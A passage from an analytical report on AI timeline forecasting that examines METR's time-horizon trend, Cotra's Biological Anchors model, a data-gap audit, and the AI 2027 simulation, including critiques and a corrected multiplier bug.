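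Other evidence does suggest a recent speed-up, at least at one company. After an 11-week investigation of Anthropic, METR reported in November 2026 that the company's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% interval was 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. But the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of it, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The disagreement matters for forecasts because a speed-up that depends on ever-faster spending will end when spending can no longer grow that fast.

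### From 12 hours to a month of work

METR counts a month of full-time work as 167 hours. That is 13.9 times the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, or 3.8 doublings. At METR's doubling time of 89 days, AI systems would reach a one-month horizon 338 days after February 2026, in January 2027. At 196 days per doubling, also a METR figure, they would reach it after 745 days, in early 2028, more than a year later.

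An error in the starting level usually matters less than an error in the slope. If the true horizon in February 2026 was 6 hours rather than 12, the system had 4.8 doublings to go instead of 3.8. The forecast date then moves later by one doubling time, which is three months at the fast rate and six and a half at the slow one. This is why the METR co-author considers the slope of the long-run trend much more important than the horizon of any particular system.

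For the same reason, the slope can stay nearly the same despite large measurement errors. If METR has overestimated every task length by a factor of two, every horizon is twice as long as it should be. On a logarithmic scale, this moves the whole line up without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler tested this by carrying the uncertainty in human times through to the final trend. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

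This defence has limits, because the level for Claude Opus 4.6 is uncertain by much more than a factor of two. The next table shows how many months after February 2026 the horizon would reach 167 hours, treating the doubling time as known.

| Horizon in February 2026 | Doubling every 89 days | Every 131 days | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 15 | 21 | 32 |
| 12 hours | 11 | 16 | 24 |
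| 66 hours | 4 | 6 | 9 |

Moving from the bottom of the interval to the top changes the date by 11 months at the fast rate and by almost two years at the slow one. The choice of doubling time changes the date by about as much.

The defence also doesn't cover errors that grow with task length, because they change the slope of the trend line instead of shifting it. Mistakes about long tasks hardly affect the horizons of older systems, which pass only short tasks, but they do affect those of the newest systems. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of the METR co-author, has pointed out that most of the longer tasks lack measured human completion times. If METR has consistently overestimated or underestimated their lengths, it may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility, which can't be tested with public data, that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger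 people, who finished sooner than the usual participants would have. The long tasks would then look too short, and the true growth would be faster than the measured growth.

The effect may be modest, though. Over two years of doubling every 89 days, a horizon grows by 8.2 doublings. If the first horizon is correct and the final one is 40% too low or too high, the error is less than one doubling, and the doubling time calculated from those two points would be off by roughly a tenth. A much larger distortion would be needed to turn a 196-day doubling time into an 89-day one.

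The original paper extended its trend line to a 167-hour horizon in 2030. Even with a doubling time of 196 days, a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 would reach 167 hours about two years earlier than that. The slope may have been right for the period it covered, but the newest systems are well above the line.

### Four growth curves that fit the same data

All these dates assume that the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate. A Bayesian re-analysis of METR's data, covering systems up to GPT-5.2, tested that assumption against three alternatives. It combined METR's two steps in one statistical model, so that uncertainty about each system's ability carried over into the estimated trend.

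The model also gives each task a difficulty, which depends partly on how long the task takes humans and partly on its other features. A task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length is as hard for an AI system as an ordinary task 4.7 times as long.

The re-analysis then fitted four curves to ability over time: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law that could bend either way, and a curve that levelled off. The straight line corresponds to steady exponential growth in the horizon. The fitted quadratic and power law both gave superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

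All four curves fit the data about equally well. Each had a Brier score (the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and actual results) of 0.067. A separate measure of how well they predicted individual data points differed by only about six points, too little to choose between them. Their forecasts diverge quickly beyond the data. The curve that levels off almost never reaches a one-month horizon, while the others all eventually do.

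A small bend that is invisible in two years of data can become enormous afterwards. Suppose that horizons double three times a year, and compare this with a curve that bends slightly upwards:

Steady growth: doublings = 3t

Slight acceleration: doublings = 3t + 0.3t² − 0.1

Here t is the number of years from the middle of the record. Between t = −1 and t = 1, the period the data cover, the two horizons differ by at most 15%. METR's estimates for single systems are far less precise than that. At t = 5, four years after the data end, the accelerating horizon is about 170 times as long as the steady one.

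A METR researcher replied that the re-analysis had used only the newer data, although METR's record goes back to 2019, and expected some of the curves to fit the early years badly. The analyst then added the older systems and reran the re-analysis, and the curves still fit about equally well, with differences of at most three points. The longer record has a visible kink because growth was slower before about 2024, and none of the smooth curves fits it well. The analyst also questioned whether data on systems from 2019 is of much use for predicting the coming years.

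METR favors an exponential curve partly because its original paper found that it fitted much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. That comparison ended in March 2025 and did not include the gentler accelerating curves of the re-analysis. METR rejects S-curves because it has seen no slowdown and because small changes in the early data can produce very different ceilings. This instability is a good reason to distrust any particular S-curve forecast, such as the one by Ge and colleagues, but it is not evidence that no ceiling exists.

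The exchange also exposed a problem with the 80% horizon, which can be defined in two ways. It can be the task length at which a system has an 80% chance of passing a task of average difficulty for that length, or the length at which it has an 80% chance of passing a random task, which may be unusually hard. The two definitions agree at 50%, but at 80% they differ by roughly a factor of ten. For the newest system in one version of the re-analysis, the 80% horizon was around 110 minutes for an average task and 5 minutes for a random one, compared with METR's figure of 42 minutes.

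METR's researchers said that their method comes closer to the random-task definition, since it fits all tasks of a given length together, hard and easy. The author had first thought the opposite but withdrew the claim. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model, and his 80% horizons were about twice METR's published ones, whereas the re-analysis put them far lower. He suspected that the re-analysis had mistaken errors in the estimated task lengths for real differences in difficulty. If so, its 5-minute estimate is too low. But the data constrain the 80% horizon only weakly, since competent analysts have reached widely different values from almost the same results.

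### Test tasks and real work

A reliable trend on METR's tasks might still be a poor guide to work outside the test set. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace human workers. He objects that the human times came from a small, unrepresentative group and that the tasks differ from real jobs. Every task must be automatically gradable, which leaves little room for judgement. None involves working with or against others, and few require careful use of a limited resource.

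His complaint about the people mostly concerns the level of the horizons. These people are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. Using faster or slower people would change all the task lengths together, and ErnestScribbler's results suggest that this would barely change the doubling time.

The unrealistic tasks are a more serious problem, and METR agrees with much of the description. People attempting its tasks have little context, like a new employee or a freelancer, so they need longer than someone who already knows the project. AI systems do worse on messier tasks, and their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic scorer. Horizons also differ between fields, and METR found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for its software tasks.

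If the time horizon in another field is shorter but grows at the same rate, the gap merely delays the forecast. A 100-fold gap is 6.6 doublings, or about 19 months at one doubling every 89 days. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields. Slower growth on real work would damage the forecast more, and Naam argues that this is already happening.

He uses data that AI companies have released about their own employees' use of AI. He estimates that the 80% time horizon on real tasks is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as high, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's real-task horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's extrapolated trend.

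Some of the gap comes from the definition of task length. An expert may finish a METR task up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed, so an hour of expert work inside an AI company may equal up to ten hours on METR's scale. The 16-minute figure also includes Naam's correction for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Without that correction, OpenAI's figure is even lower.

His evidence about growth covers only a few months at one company. Employees decide what to hand over to AI, and they may choose harder work as the systems improve, which would hide some of the progress. But the usual defence of METR's trend cannot account for slower growth. If the horizon for real work doubles half as often as the horizon for test tasks, the gap between them keeps widening, and the dates taken from METR's chart are too early for real work, with later dates off by more.

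### METR's update of November 2026

METR has since changed what it measures. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates skills that could speed up AI research. The update, released on 20 November, adds tasks far longer than those in the earlier set, as well as more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some capabilities continue to grow exponentially.

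Results were weaker where the work required judgement. In one task, AI systems designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers graded the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, the systems did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Systems also improved on the design task. METR rated newer systems such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas systems a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Grades like these are harder to turn into a trend than hours of human work, because nobody knows how many doublings separate them. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

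## Biological Anchors and other compute-based forecasts

A compute-based forecast starts from the computation that goes into an AI system rather than from what the system can do. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Hans Moravec compared computers with the human brain in operations per second, and in 1988 he predicted AGI for 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg reasoned similarly around 2000, and each predicted AGI for the late 2020s.

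In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, based a forecast of transformative AI (TAI) on the computation needed to train it, rather than on the speed of the brain. She defined TAI as AI with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution, and her median date for its arrival was about 2050. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, is usually called Biological Anchors or Bio Anchors. Enough has happened since then to check most of her inputs.

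### From brains to a date

Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative system with the methods of 2020. Researchers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. GPT-3, a leading language model of that year, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, so Cotra asked how much computation had gone into producing a brain. She gave weight to six answers, which Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* summarises.

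| Anchor | Comparison | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A neural network with the brain's processing power and quick feedback | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A network with the brain's processing power and as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As short horizon, with slower feedback | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
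| Long horizon | As short horizon, with very slow feedback | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low. "Horizon" here means the amount of data needed to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. A network that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, while one that learns to run month-long projects might get it once a month. This horizon is a property of training, unlike METR's time horizon, which describes the tasks a finished system can do.

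Cotra then projected three trends from 2025 to 2100. The price of compute would halve every 2.5 years. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and double every 2 years after that, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She based this ceiling on the Manhattan and Apollo projects.

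The medium-horizon anchor shows how the parts combine. At Cotra's prices, $1 billion in 2025 buys 4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 75 million times too little. Closing that gap takes about 26 doublings. Each year, higher spending supplies half a doubling and cheaper compute supplies 0.4. Better algorithms supply another 0.4 if the compute needed halves every 2.5 years. At 1.3 doublings a year, the gap closes after 20 years, in 2045. (This simplified version ignores the ceiling on spending and any gains in efficiency before 2025.)

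The full model repeats the calculation over the whole range of requirements. It gave an 8% probability of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

### Which inputs aged badly

The table compares Cotra's inputs with later estimates. Genewein and colleagues used the later growth rates for hardware and spending to estimate effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. The last row uses data from the research organisation Epoch AI, as reported in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective by Scott Alexander on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

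| Input | Assumed in 2020 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute needed, with 2020 methods | 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP | Still unknown |
| Compute per dollar in 2020 | 10^17 FLOP | Almost 10^18 FLOP |
| Growth in compute per dollar | 1.3x a year | 1.5x a year |
| Growth in spending on the largest run | About 2.2x a year to 2025, then 1.4x | 2.5x a year |
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | 1.2x to 1.4x a year | 3x a year |
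| Growth in effective compute | About 2.5x a year after 2025 | 10.7x a year |

Alexander considers Cotra's forecasts of prices and spending impressively close. That is fair for the years up to 2025, when she expected a rapid build-up, but she expected growth in spending to slow sharply afterwards. He says she expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, but that is Epoch AI's figure for physical compute alone. Her own factors multiply to about 2.5x.

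Changing one input at a time in the medium-horizon example shows how much each error matters.

| Change to the example | Years after 2025 |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Almost ten times more compute per dollar at the start | 18 |
| Short-horizon anchor | 14 |
| Long-horizon anchor | 27 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year | 11 |
| Effective compute grows 10.7x a year | 8 |

A nearly tenfold error in the starting price moves the date by only two or three years, while the error in algorithmic efficiency moves it by almost ten. (With Cotra's ceiling on spending, the last case would take slightly longer than eight years.) Moving from the short horizon to the long one adds 13 years at Cotra's growth rates and about five at 10.7x a year. The choice of horizon therefore matters a good deal at Cotra's rates, although Alexander argues that it hardly matters when the total gap is so large.

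### How fast algorithms improve

Cotra took her efficiency forecast mainly from a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019, stopping each one when it matched AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The 2019 model needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The compute required halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of roughly 1.7x a year.

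She then lengthened the halving time because she expected slower progress towards a transformative system, which nobody could yet test. Image recognition, by contrast, was a narrow problem with a clear benchmark that many researchers could work on directly. Her reasoning was plausible, but it moved the estimate in the wrong direction. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, meaning that researchers had already found the simple improvements, and Alexander reports later research that measured progress ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones.

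However, the adjustment explains less than half of the error. Even at the unadjusted 1.7x a year, the example above takes 16 years. Six models of one kind were too little evidence about the systems Cotra wanted to forecast. She wrote that she had done "very little research" on the subject and had spent less time on it than on any other main component of her model. She also warned in her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, that many of the inputs were not well established.

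Recent estimates still disagree, partly because they measure different things. The figure of about 3x a year is the fall in the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy. Another estimate, about 6x with a range from 1x to 50x, is for the compute needed to reach a given score on a scale that combines many benchmarks. Estimates of 16x to 60x are catch-up rates, which measure the fall in the compute needed to match an existing system's ability. Later developers may find this easier because they know the result is possible, and some can train on the earlier system's output. A forecast of the first transformative system requires the rate at the frontier, so a modeller cannot simply use a catch-up rate.

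Even for the middle estimate, the date depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. With physical compute growing 3.6x a year, the medium-horizon example takes about 14 years if efficiency does not improve and under four years if it improves 50x a year.

### Revised dates

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to 2040 and her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Her main reason was that she had lowered the bar from a system that could do almost any remote job to one that could automate most AI research, because she thought the resulting systems could then automate the rest. The lower bar also made the short-horizon anchor more plausible. Deep learning had continued to improve with scale, and some benchmark scores had risen faster than forecasters expected.

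She also corrected her starting price for compute. She had based it on an outdated chip and on public rental rates rather than the discounted rates large companies get, and she had underestimated how fully developers use their chips. Together, these errors had made compute look almost ten times too expensive. She admitted she had put little thought into her trend lines for efficiency, and she expected growing investment in research to speed up progress. She worried she was updating too slowly, since a large revision would make people doubt her earlier judgement, but she also noted that most of her friends already believed in short timelines.

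Other forecasters' inputs moved the date in the opposite direction. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, put the answers of superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) into Cotra's model. In 2022 the superforecasters expected the price of compute to halve every 4.1 years and spending on the largest run to double every 8.4 years. With those inputs, the model's median date moved to about 2090. They expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but only for image recognition, and this was not enough to offset their other inputs.

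By 2023, some of these inputs were already wrong. The superforecasters had expected the largest training run to cost $35 million by the end of 2024, but a more expensive run had already taken place. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion in 2025 was still more than ten times Epoch AI's estimate for the most expensive run so far. Her price forecast was also wrong, but closer than the superforecasters' forecast.

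In 2023 Tom Davidson built a successor that added the effect of AI on AI research, and its median was 2043. In 2025 John Crox replaced its inputs with Epoch AI's figures and got 2030. *Takeoff speeds update* reran Davidson's model with effective compute growing about 12x a year instead of 2.5x, and with new estimates of how much research AI can already automate. Its mean date for full automation of the economy is also 2030. Both reruns use Davidson's equations and Epoch AI's data, so their agreement adds little confidence. Sarma and colleagues point out that influential compute-based models still lack independent validation.

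### Objections to the method

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejected Cotra's approach before anyone could check her inputs. He did not believe that the amount of computation the brain uses showed how much an AI system would need. He also expected researchers to find new methods that a steady rate of efficiency gains could not represent. He argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s to produce advanced AI, the many people looking for better ones would probably succeed sooner.

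Alexander replies that no such break had occurred by early 2026. He thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date, but that existing methods brought it forward. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes this. Since 2024, developers have improved results by letting systems compute for longer while they answer, which Cotra's model of training compute leaves out. The essay estimates that GPT-5 took at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation took about a hundred times as much as the one before. A commenter defends Cotra, arguing that the gains from longer answers are limited because such answers soon cost more than hiring a person.

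The dispute depends partly on how modellers classify gains. If a system achieves more with the same training compute, a modeller can record the gain as algorithmic efficiency, whatever caused it. Cotra's framework can therefore account for almost any new method after the fact, but it doesn't help predict when one will arrive or how large the gain will be.

A separate objection is to averaging the anchors. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* accepts averaging when the individual estimates are reasonable, but Cotra's evolution anchor treats the average ancestor as a nematode worm and multiplies its computation by about 10^21 animals alive at any time. According to the essay, there is no reason to think this number has any bearing on AI. David Roodman had already criticised the report's "ecumenical" treatment of the anchors in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* (April 2020). Alexander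 answers that removing all but the most plausible anchor barely changes the median, because the extreme anchors cancel out. But the evolution anchor still makes very late dates more likely, and the cancellation is not evidence that the middle anchor is right.

The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's elaborate model depended on one or two uncertain trends, mainly the falling price of compute. He also singled out the efficiency forecast's reliance on one paper. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that Cotra had used single values for these trends instead of ranges, which made the model overconfident. He also correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed, though he had two more years of data. Alexander thinks ranges and a formal sensitivity analysis might have exposed the problem in advance.

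Holden Karnofsky conceded many of the specific criticisms but defended the model in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He argued that training one enormous network is a brute-force route to transformative AI, so the date when such training becomes affordable can serve as a rough latest date for transformative AI to arrive. On this reading, arrival in 2030 would not contradict a median of 2050. But the model also gave transformative AI less than a 10% chance of arriving before 2030, and readers who used that figure had no warning that it was only a lower bound.

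### Can anyone fit a better version today?

A successor can easily use newer growth rates, as the reruns did, but replacing the anchors is harder. Ideally, a modeller would compare the training compute of many AI systems with their measured abilities, then extrapolate to the ability that a transformative system needs. Costa's audit, a single-author preprint, found only seven systems with both a compute estimate and a METR horizon, and the gaps in the data follow a pattern.

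| Type of system | Compute only | Horizon only | Both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 1 | 19 | 7 | 27 |
| Open-weight | 35 | 0 | 0 | 35 |

Every open-weight system in the sample, meaning one that anyone can download, had a compute estimate but no METR horizon. Most closed systems, which developers keep on their own computers, had a horizon but no compute estimate. Compute estimates were missing for all the selected closed releases from 2026, so it is also hard to check whether compute for the newest systems is still growing as fast as assumed in the reruns.

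#### Why the gaps bias the result

Costa thinks the data are unlikely to be missing at random, because disclosure depends on the developer, the year and whether the system is open. Data are missing at random when, given what else is known about a system, the chance that a value is missing does not depend on the value itself. Statisticians can then estimate the missing values from similar systems. If the missing figures had been lost by accident, the seven complete records would be a small but fair sample.

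If a company stops publishing compute figures when its training runs become much larger than its rivals', a modeller who fills the gaps using published systems will underestimate the hidden runs and credit their extra ability to better algorithms. If companies instead hide how little compute a new method needs, the modeller will overestimate the compute and give algorithms too little credit. The public record does not show which is more common, and adding more open-weight systems of the same kind would not reveal it. The seven complete records also come from a limited period, so a line fitted to them cannot separate the effect of compute from that of better data or methods.

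#### Why a new test version breaks a series

Test designers replace tests that become too easy or contain errors. If every new score were the same multiple of the old one, a modeller could rescale the old scores and continue the series. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured on both Time Horizon 1.0 and 1.1. A fixed multiple would give a slope of 1 on a logarithmic scale, but the fitted slope was 1.21, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39.

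With that slope, two systems whose scores differ by a factor of four on the old version differ by a factor of about 5.3 on the new one. Progress therefore looks about 20% faster on the new version, even though the systems are the same. METR's doubling times since 2024 differ by about this much, at 109 days on the old tasks and 89 on the new ones. A modeller who joins old scores directly to new ones would mistake part of the effect of changing the test for a change in AI.

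The choice of scale matters too. Costa compared six systems on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro. The slope was 1.31 on raw percentages but 0.98 on a logit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The logit result looks like a simple shift, but six systems are too few to establish one. Costa estimates that both comparisons could reliably detect only departures of about 25% or more from a slope of 1. Detecting a 10% departure would take roughly 23 to 31 systems tested on both versions.

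#### Why most of the evidence counts as one source

METR's programme supplied 73% of the 71 results. Costa measures this concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares of all sources, which is 1 if a single source supplies everything and 0.5 if two supply half each. Here it is 0.54, equivalent to fewer than two equal sources, although the record lists 16. Only six of the results came from peer-reviewed publications.

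The audit covers only public information. Developers know how much compute they used and may be able to fit a much better model privately. Outside researchers could supply some of the missing data by measuring the time horizons of open-weight systems, whose compute is already known, but the result might not apply to closed frontier systems.

Costa also accepts that a forecast based on release dates, such as an extension of METR's trend, can be useful when compute figures are missing. But a modeller who relies on such a forecast has no estimate of how much past growth came from compute, so they cannot calculate how much progress would slow if spending stopped rising.

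## The AI 2027 timelines model and its successors

Davidson's successor to Biological Anchors included AI speeding up AI research. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published the best-known model with such a feedback loop alongside AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become superintelligent. The project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had earlier worked at OpenAI. Almost a million people visited the story's website within weeks.

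### The 2025 simulation

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) simulates when the leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder". To meet the definition, the company must be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers. Each agent must do the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition doesn't cover choosing which experiments to run.

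The simpler of their two methods extends METR's 80% time horizon, starting from the 15 minutes that METR had measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about 10 years, while Jurkovic thought 1.5 months would be enough. Both assumed the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's long-run rate and the faster rate since 2024. Lifland gave a 45% probability to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth and 10% to slowing growth. Jurkovic gave them 50%, 40% and 10%.

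In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The table shows how much this matters with the central values and a 2,000-hour working year.

| Horizon to reach | Doublings from 15 minutes | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
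| Infinite | No limit | Never | 45 months |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times as high as Jurkovic's. Reaching it takes more than two extra years with steady doubling, but only eight extra months on the accelerating curve.

The program then shortens these times to account for AI's contribution to research. It treats half of all progress as coming from algorithms and half from compute. A multiplier on the algorithmic half starts at about 1.1 and, in Lifland's version, rises to 8.5 by the time the superhuman coder arrives. Smaller adjustments account for the time needed to make the system fast and cheap, and for the gap between a company's internal and public models. The program runs many times, drawing most inputs at random from wide ranges, to produce a distribution of dates. Both authors' medians from this method fell in 2027.

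Their second method starts from the date when AI systems match the best human on RE-Bench, the set of optimisation tasks that METR also uses. It then adds time for the remaining gaps, such as handling large codebases and working without outside feedback. This gave medians of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for a group of professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch.

After allowing for geopolitics and other factors outside the models, Lifland's overall median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028. The scenario uses 2027, which they considered among the most likely years. Their medians were later because their distributions had long tails of late dates.

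### A curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked out what the superexponential curve implies. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less, the time needed for n doublings is:

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 45 months. The formula therefore gives an infinite horizon around the start of 2029, whatever the horizon was in 2025, and a complex number for 2030.

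This makes the starting horizon almost irrelevant. When a Reddit user replaced the 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026. The change adds about 36 doublings, but these delay Jurkovic's threshold by only 15 months on the accelerating curve. The median moved further, to 2035, because some simulations use steady growth.

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the speed of doubling depends on what AI systems can do, not on the date. If a doubling from 15 to 30 minutes takes 4.5 months, the one before it, from 7.5 to 15 minutes, should take 5 months. Halving the starting horizon then delays the forecast by 5 months, whereas in titotal's test it delays Jurkovic's threshold by less than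 two months. The response explains how to use the curve consistently but doesn't provide evidence for it.

Titotal found little such evidence. One original argument was that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. If so, older models existed earlier than METR's chart implies, which makes the true growth slower, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument. Another argument was METR's faster doubling since 2024, which rested on few data points and could have been a one-off gain from training models to act as agents. The authors now agree that this is also weak evidence.

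They kept the curve anyway, and have since said that they should have given it more than 45%. They rely mainly on two conceptual arguments. The first is that an AI system that beats people at coding tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. If such a system is possible at a finite level of computing and algorithms, growth must become superexponential at some point. The second is that long projects draw repeatedly on the same skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, so improving those skills helps with many long tasks at once. Titotal doubts that longer tasks become easier to master for today's systems, because these systems learn from examples and the internet has many more tutorials for one-week jobs than for one-year jobs.

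Even if the first argument is right, growth could stay close to exponential until just before the end. The authors' best guess is that the acceleration starts earlier, but they are very uncertain about its shape. Lifland tried estimating the relative difficulty of longer tasks without looking at what his answers implied for the model. His estimates implied that each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before when he compared hours with weeks, and 30% less when he compared weeks with years. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 64 months at 7% and after 15 months at 30%. The April 2025 model had set this number at 10%, with no uncertainty.

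### Text, code and graph

The text describes the second method as fitting an S-curve to past RE-Bench scores to find when AI would match the best human. Titotal found no such fit in the simulation code, which instead used date ranges the forecasters had entered themselves. The fitted curve gave an 80% interval from early 2026 to early 2027, while Lifland entered September 2025 to January 2031. The authors replied that the fit had informed their judgement and that their text listed the adjusted dates, but they agreed that the text should have been clearer and rewrote it. Titotal withdrew an earlier accusation that they had left those dates out of the text altogether.

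To fit the curve, the authors also guessed that scores would level off at about 2.0, a third above the best human score. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the curve levelled off almost immediately. The authors dropped RE-Bench from their next model.

A widely shared graph showed past METR horizons along a curve that continued to superhuman coding in 2027, but the simulation had not produced that curve. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, who wrote the story's text, shared versions with newer data points as tentative support for the forecast. According to the caption, each doubling took 15% less time than the last, while the model used 10%. The graph also left out the two oldest AI systems, which fit the curve less well. The authors later found that a coding error had bent the curve even more than the caption stated.

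They apologised for the graph. They also pointed out that the real model's central path was lower in 2025 than the published curve, so plotting it would have made the new data points look like stronger support. That may be so, but readers who compared those points with the published curve were not testing the model's actual forecast.

Titotal also drew six curves through METR's data, each with a plausible story behind it. Depending on the curve, a superhuman coder arrives anywhere from 2026 to the mid-2030s, or never. The AI 2027 authors liked this part of the critique and said it would have suited their own blog.

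### A bug worth nine months

The most consequential error was in how the program calculated the speed-up from AI research. Halfway to the superhuman coder, it set the multiplier to 3.06, the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5. Lifland had meant to average only the gains above 1, which are 0.1 and 7.5. Their geometric mean is 0.87, so the multiplier should have been 1.87.

A simplified calculation with central values, leaving out the smaller adjustments, shows the effect on the time to Lifland's threshold.

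| Growth of the horizon | No speed-up from AI | As published | As intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady doubling | 73 months | 38 months | 48 months |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 37 months | 19 months | 24 months |

In the full simulation, fixing this bug moves the median by about nine months. Titotal found the problem by running the model backwards, which gave a multiplier of about 0.6 for 2022. That would mean early AI tools had slowed research by 40%. The corrected multiplier can't fall below 1. The corrected model also fits past horizons better in the superexponential case. The authors attribute this largely to luck, since they had not run this check before publishing.

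They paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. Together with a few the authors made themselves, the corrections moved Lifland's median on the first method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The authors consider a correction of that size normal in a young field and note that 30% is still a substantial chance.

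### Why feedback makes the date fragile

A simpler model shows why small choices about feedback have such large effects. Let A stand for AI capability, and let A also set how much research gets done. Then:

Growth of A per unit of time = A^(1+d)

The number d combines two opposing effects. More capable AI does more research, which raises d, but each further improvement may be harder to find, which lowers it. If d is zero, the two effects cancel and A doubles at regular intervals. Otherwise, each doubling takes 2^(−d) times as long as the one before.

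| d | Each doubling compared with the last | First two doublings | Ten doublings | Ten doublings, if the first takes 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 15% longer | 2.15 times the first | 20.2 times the first | 91 months |
| 0 | The same | 2 times | 10 times | 45 months |
| +0.2 | 13% shorter | 1.87 times | 5.8 times | 26 months |

The fastest and slowest versions are less than six weeks apart after two doublings, which is too small a gap to detect with noisy measurements, but more than five years apart after ten.

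The 10% shrinkage in AI 2027 corresponds to a d of about 0.15, before the program adds any speed-up from AI research. Titotal pointed out that even the path labelled "exponential" becomes superexponential once the speed-up applies, and the authors have since relabelled it. They reasonably defend including both effects, because one describes how hard longer tasks are and the other how fast research goes. But an error in either one compounds with the other.

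### How much AI already speeds up AI research

The multiplier in the simulation started as a guess. Better evidence arrived in 2026, most of it from Anthropic. Surveys of the company's staff estimated the speed-up in coding at 1.25 times, then at 4 times seven months later. An experiment by METR found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, although METR considered this too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) weighed these and other estimates, and Kokotajlo settled on a multiplier of 2.

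Anthropic also rates how much of its research AI does. It estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, but it used its own models to make the ratings.

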